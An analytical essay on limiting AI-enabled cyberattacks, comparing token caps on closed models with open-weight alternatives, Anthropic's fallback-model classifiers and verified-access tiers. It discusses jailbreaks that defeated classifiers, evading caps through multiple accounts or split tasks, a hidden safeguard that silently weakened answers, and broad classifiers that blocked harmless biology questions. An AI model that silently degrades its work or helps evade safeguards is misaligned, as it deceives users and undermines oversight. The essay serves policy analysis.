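Meta released its programming model openly because the model scored no higher than open-weight models that people could already download. This test is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer applies it, each can release a model slightly better than the last without appearing to add much risk. Meta also excluded attackers who retrain the model from its assessment, although retraining is one of the main things that open weights allow.

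### When an unlimited open-weight model wins

An attacker can choose between a capped closed model and an uncapped open-weight one. The effect of the cap is therefore:

effect of cap = better of (closed model uncapped, open model) − better of (closed model capped, open model)

A cap on a closed model has no effect if an attacker can use an open-weight model that is as capable as the uncapped closed model. The cap has its full effect if the closed model is still more capable than the open-weight one when capped. If the open-weight model falls between the two, the attacker switches to it and loses only part of the capability the cap was meant to remove.

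AISI's estimates give some idea of which case applies. Closed models can reliably complete 2-hour hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 14-hour tasks with 50 million. The length of task they can complete with 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, they should manage tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times shorter with the same number of tokens. The table shows what happens if open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as closed models do, and if they gain nothing.

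| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Open-weight, keeps improving | 43–50 minutes | 5–6 hours |
| Open-weight, reaches a plateau | 43–50 minutes | 43–50 minutes |

Suppose a provider caps the closed model at 2.5 million tokens per task. Without an open-weight alternative, the longest task an attacker can complete drops from one that would take a human 14 hours to one that would take 2. If an open-weight model keeps improving with more tokens, the attacker switches to it and can still complete tasks of 5 or 6 hours, so the cap doesn't prevent a four-hour attack. If the open-weight model plateaus, the capped closed model is still the better choice, and the attacker is limited to 2-hour tasks.

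If the improvement continued on the same trend beyond 50 million tokens, a patient attacker could close the rest of the gap. An open-weight model would need roughly 200 to 250 million tokens to match the closed model's 14 hours, which would cost $90 to $115 at GLM-5.2's price.

Lyptus Research's figures also support this. They show open-weight models trailing the best closed models by 5.7 months, and the length of tasks that models can complete recently doubling every 5.7 months. An open-weight model should therefore manage tasks half as long as the best closed model can. Lyptus also found that giving a closed model five times as many tokens more than tripled the length of the tasks it could complete. An open-weight model that gained as much from extra tokens would overtake a closed model limited to the original token budget.

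Open-weight models show both patterns. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones", then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Smaller models plateau much sooner. In Meta's hacking tests, attempts longer than 15 minutes almost never produced another success. None of the four open-weight models fully took over any of the ten practice machines, even with hints.

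Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so repetition could help. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A closed model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time needs only two attempts. The open-weight user would need about 2.2 billion tokens, compared with 200 million for the closed model. But one success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

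*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used Firefox's published security fixes to build working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded against all six releases tested, for about $1,000 each. Similar attacks on Chrome failed even after about $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't consider this failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

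If GLM-5.3 costs as much per token as GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. That many tokens would cost about $1,850 at the price AISI gives for Claude Opus. An attacker using Claude would therefore exceed the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's lowest tier and need four accounts or a higher tier. A tighter limit on Claude would not protect Firefox's users, because the attacker could carry out the whole attack with GLM-5.3.

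The experiment also shows how much skill still matters. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, which included running early tests and building a realistic test environment. An attacker would have to do some of this work too, with either kind of model.

These comparisons probably overstate the closed models' advantage. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. If a closed model refuses a request and the attacker can't get around the refusal, even a weak open-weight model is more useful to the attacker, and the cap on the closed model makes no difference. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adapt its test setup to them.

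### A model running in compromised cloud systems

Attackers can also avoid paying for hardware. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it suspected a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of installing an open-weight model in cloud systems it had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America and kept access to some of their networks for more than a year.

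When attackers steal access to a closed model, the victim also pays the bill, but the provider still receives the requests and can examine them. Here, no AI company could see what UNC6508 asked the model to do, so detection depended much more on the victims, some of whom had previously failed to notice the group for over a year. Anthropic, by contrast, could detect the 2025 Claude Code campaign because Claude ran on its servers.

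The victim's cloud provider may still limit how many servers the account, and therefore the group, can rent. At $24 an hour, one server running continuously would add about $17,500 to the victim's monthly bill. A small business should notice that, but a research institute that already rents many such machines might not. Ticong therefore advises organisations to trace unusual computing use to an approved project and a known owner.

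Ticong doesn't name the model or describe what the group achieved with it, so the case shows that attackers have this option but not how much it helps them. Axios reports another possible example from August, in which attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to researchers at the security company Dream. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so these attackers may still have faced a provider's limits.

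### The dispute over the remaining gap

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run open-weight models are a more urgent problem than closed ones. Saxe thinks most cybercriminals aren't held back by any single task and would benefit from agents that help with many. GLM-5.2 is good enough for much of that work, so a closed model's greater ability matters little. On this view, tighter limits on closed models would mostly inconvenience legitimate customers.

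The case for keeping limits is that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time. AISI calls this a preparation window, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use such a window by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. But Anthropic did this by restricting who could use the model, and a rate limit on a model open to everyone would have given defenders much less of a head start.

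The value of the extra time depends on how much harm follows when it runs out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster, and that little had visibly changed in the first month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert still largely holds this view, but with less confidence after a wave of serious software flaws in October. Lambert also points out that an attacker with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

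Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organisation, considers this overstated because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

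The evidence supports Saxe's view of attacks that open-weight models can already carry out, such as the one on Firefox. For harder attacks, a strict cap on the best closed models can still limit what an attacker with no other access to them can do, but not for long. If the lag stays at six or seven months, open-weight models will match the closed models of November 2026 by about June 2027.

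## Claude Fable's fallback model and verified access

While the best closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones, a provider can restrict access to the dangerous capabilities that open-weight models lack, without limiting every account. Anthropic does this with its Claude Fable models by passing risky requests to a weaker model. It offers Fable's underlying model to vetted people and organisations as Claude Mythos, with some safeguards relaxed.

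### How the fallback works

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. Like an effort cap, this fallback lowers the quality of answers rather than their number, but it affects only flagged requests.

The biology classifier was deliberately broad, so Fable 5 at first handed almost every biology question to its fallback model, including ones that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It is also hard to tell dangerous research from medicine. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

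Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards, apart from one addition in July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government had imposed export controls on the model because of a jailbreak, and that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier to block the jailbreak. The September figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

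| Date (2026) | Change | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July | New classifier against one jailbreak | Blocks it in over 99% of cases |
| August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Narrower cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

The 5 per cent figure includes sessions that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false-positive rate, but most of the flagged sessions were probably legitimate. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught it, a fallback rate of 5 per cent would affect 499 harmless sessions for each malicious one. The later reductions can't simply be applied to the 5 per cent, because it covers all topics and Anthropic changed the cybersecurity safeguards in between.

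Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws, but requests to exploit them still go to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, which include much of virology, toxicology and drug design.

Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable 5.2, released in November. It is less clear whether the other rules are unchanged, because the help page that lists them covers only Fable 5 and 5.1. The cheaper Opus 5 and 5.5 also have a fallback for a narrow set of higher-risk requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

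A fallback removes only the difference in ability between the two models. Scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that this difference can be small. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scores 67.6. On a protein design test, the scores are 85.1 and 82.6. If Opus 5.5 were the fallback, most of the protection would have to come from its own safeguards. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are older, so they probably give an attacker less help, but their safeguards still matter. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

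### The safeguard users couldn't see

Fable 5's system card described a fourth safeguard, which the launch post left out. This safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, including systems for training them and AI chip design. Fable 5 kept answering these requests itself instead of handing them to another model, but Anthropic made it less effective and did not tell the user.

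*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay published the day after the launch, quotes the passage in full. The methods listed in the passage include changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which alter the model's internal activity as it works) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30 per cent or more of their requests.

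Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it also wanted a technical barrier against the companies most willing to break those terms.

The passage doesn't explain why the safeguard had to be hidden. The critic suggests that a visible block gives people testing the safeguards feedback on every attempt, whereas a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognise. The critic then asks why the safeguards against cyberattacks aren't hidden too, if this reasoning holds. One answer is that a hidden limit on cybersecurity work could be dangerous, since a defender might trust a falsely clean result and leave a real flaw unfixed.

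The critic's main objection is that nobody can report a false positive they can't see. Anthropic would lose information it could use to make its classifiers more precise, along with much of its incentive to do so, and it could widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguard affected their own projects, because much of their work resembles frontier development. The critic also sees a danger in one company deciding who may use AI to build AI, especially when the restriction makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

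Anthropic made the safeguard visible by 11 June, two days after the launch. Like other flagged requests, those about frontier development now go to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. According to a commenter on the essay, the change initially came with a much higher rate of false positives. Another reader had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the answers were still good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. By September, Anthropic's false-positive rates were lower for biology, distillation and frontier development than for cybersecurity.

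The critic was right about feedback. Anthropic presents the narrower safeguards in Fable 5.1 partly as a response to complaints from customers, who could complain only because they had seen the blocks.

### Who gets verified access

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026, later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and has since opened applications to a wider group. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

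| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

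An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. A thief could then use a stolen key for a week at most, compared with roughly three weeks in the hacking case Anthropic reported. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys.

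The upper two tiers also require organisations to run background checks and use devices they control. Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence of their work, such as security certifications, a redacted test report or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every top-tier application with the US government.

Some organisations may not qualify, however well they document their work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access.

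Some safeguards still apply after approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and leaves its biology safeguards on. By default, it also keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Under the programme's terms, approved companies can't let their customers send prompts to the model, so they can't resell access.

Approval does not bring higher usage limits. Mythos follows the same rules as Fable, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* applies those rules to all three Fable versions. On the Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable can together use up to half of the weekly allowance, while Pro subscribers pay for their use of either. Both have the same price per token. Verification changes what the model will help with, but a security firm that needs more volume has to get it the same way as any other customer.

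The Life Sciences Verification Program is a separate route that gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic developed this access with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so an equally qualified biologist elsewhere had to use an Opus model instead.

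OpenAI has comparable programmes. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, describes it as similar to Anthropic's programme. For the life sciences, OpenAI offers special access to select institutions that already have a service agreement with it. It considers their biosafety, security controls and what they plan to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

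### Uniform and targeted limits compared

The table compares the 2.5-million-token daily cap from the discussion of AISI's experiments with a fallback model like Fable's. The developer's task is the 8.4-million-token job from *AgentDecarbonizer*. The hacker's task is "The Last Ones", with the smallest token budget that was enough to complete it.

| User | 2.5 million tokens a day for every account | Weaker model for flagged requests |
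|---|---|---|
| Developer with an 8.4-million-token task | Finishes on the fourth day | No effect unless wrongly flagged |
| Virologist asking ten questions a day | No effect | Weaker model answers most of them |
| Hacker with 12 accounts and a 30-million-token attack | Finishes in one day | Same effect as with one account |
| Attacker who needs five answers | No effect | Weaker model answers each flagged request |

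**Burden on legitimate users.** A uniform cap restricts heavy users the most, whatever they are working on. A fallback mainly affects people in the restricted fields, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology. It also affects other users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards being triggered by unrelated tasks. For version 5.2, the gap was only 0.7 points, but that was on a test of scientific research, so it doesn't show that the safeguards have improved.

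These averages understate the disruption to automated work. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a fallback even if the user's request is harmless. On the API, a flagged request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback.

**Dependence on classifiers.** Unlike a uniform cap, a fallback requires the provider to judge what a request is for, and every harmful request that the classifier misses gets a full-strength answer. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and one partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even with any of 30 known jailbreaks added. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test, and the jailbreak that led to the export controls emerged within about three weeks of the launch.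 Even if a jailbreak defeats the classifiers completely, a rate limit can still slow a project that needs hundreds of answers.

The fallback works much better than rate limits and effort caps against attackers who use multiple accounts, because the classifier judges a request the same way whichever account sends it. The advantage is smaller for distillation and for tasks that an attacker splits into harmless-looking parts, since the provider may have to link accounts to see the pattern. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Verified access is also hard to get for many accounts, because each organisation must apply separately and the upper tiers admit only members of the team named in the application.

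No practical usage cap can stop someone who needs only five harmful answers, but a classifier might. Suppose it catches each harmful request with 95 per cent probability, independently of the others. Someone who sends five requests then has a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one full-strength answer and almost no chance of getting all five. Getting five would take about 100 requests on average, and the classifier would flag about 95 of them.

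Those flags allow a provider to limit flagged requests instead of total use. If it suspended an account at the tenth flag, each account would yield about half an answer on average, so an attacker would need about ten accounts to get five answers. Anthropic currently uses a milder deterrent. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, it charges for requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block. At Fable 5.1's price, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so the charge matters only to someone who sends a huge number of them. A strict limit on flags would hinder attackers far more, but the virologist in the table could reach it on the first day, so the provider would have to verify such users before enforcing it.
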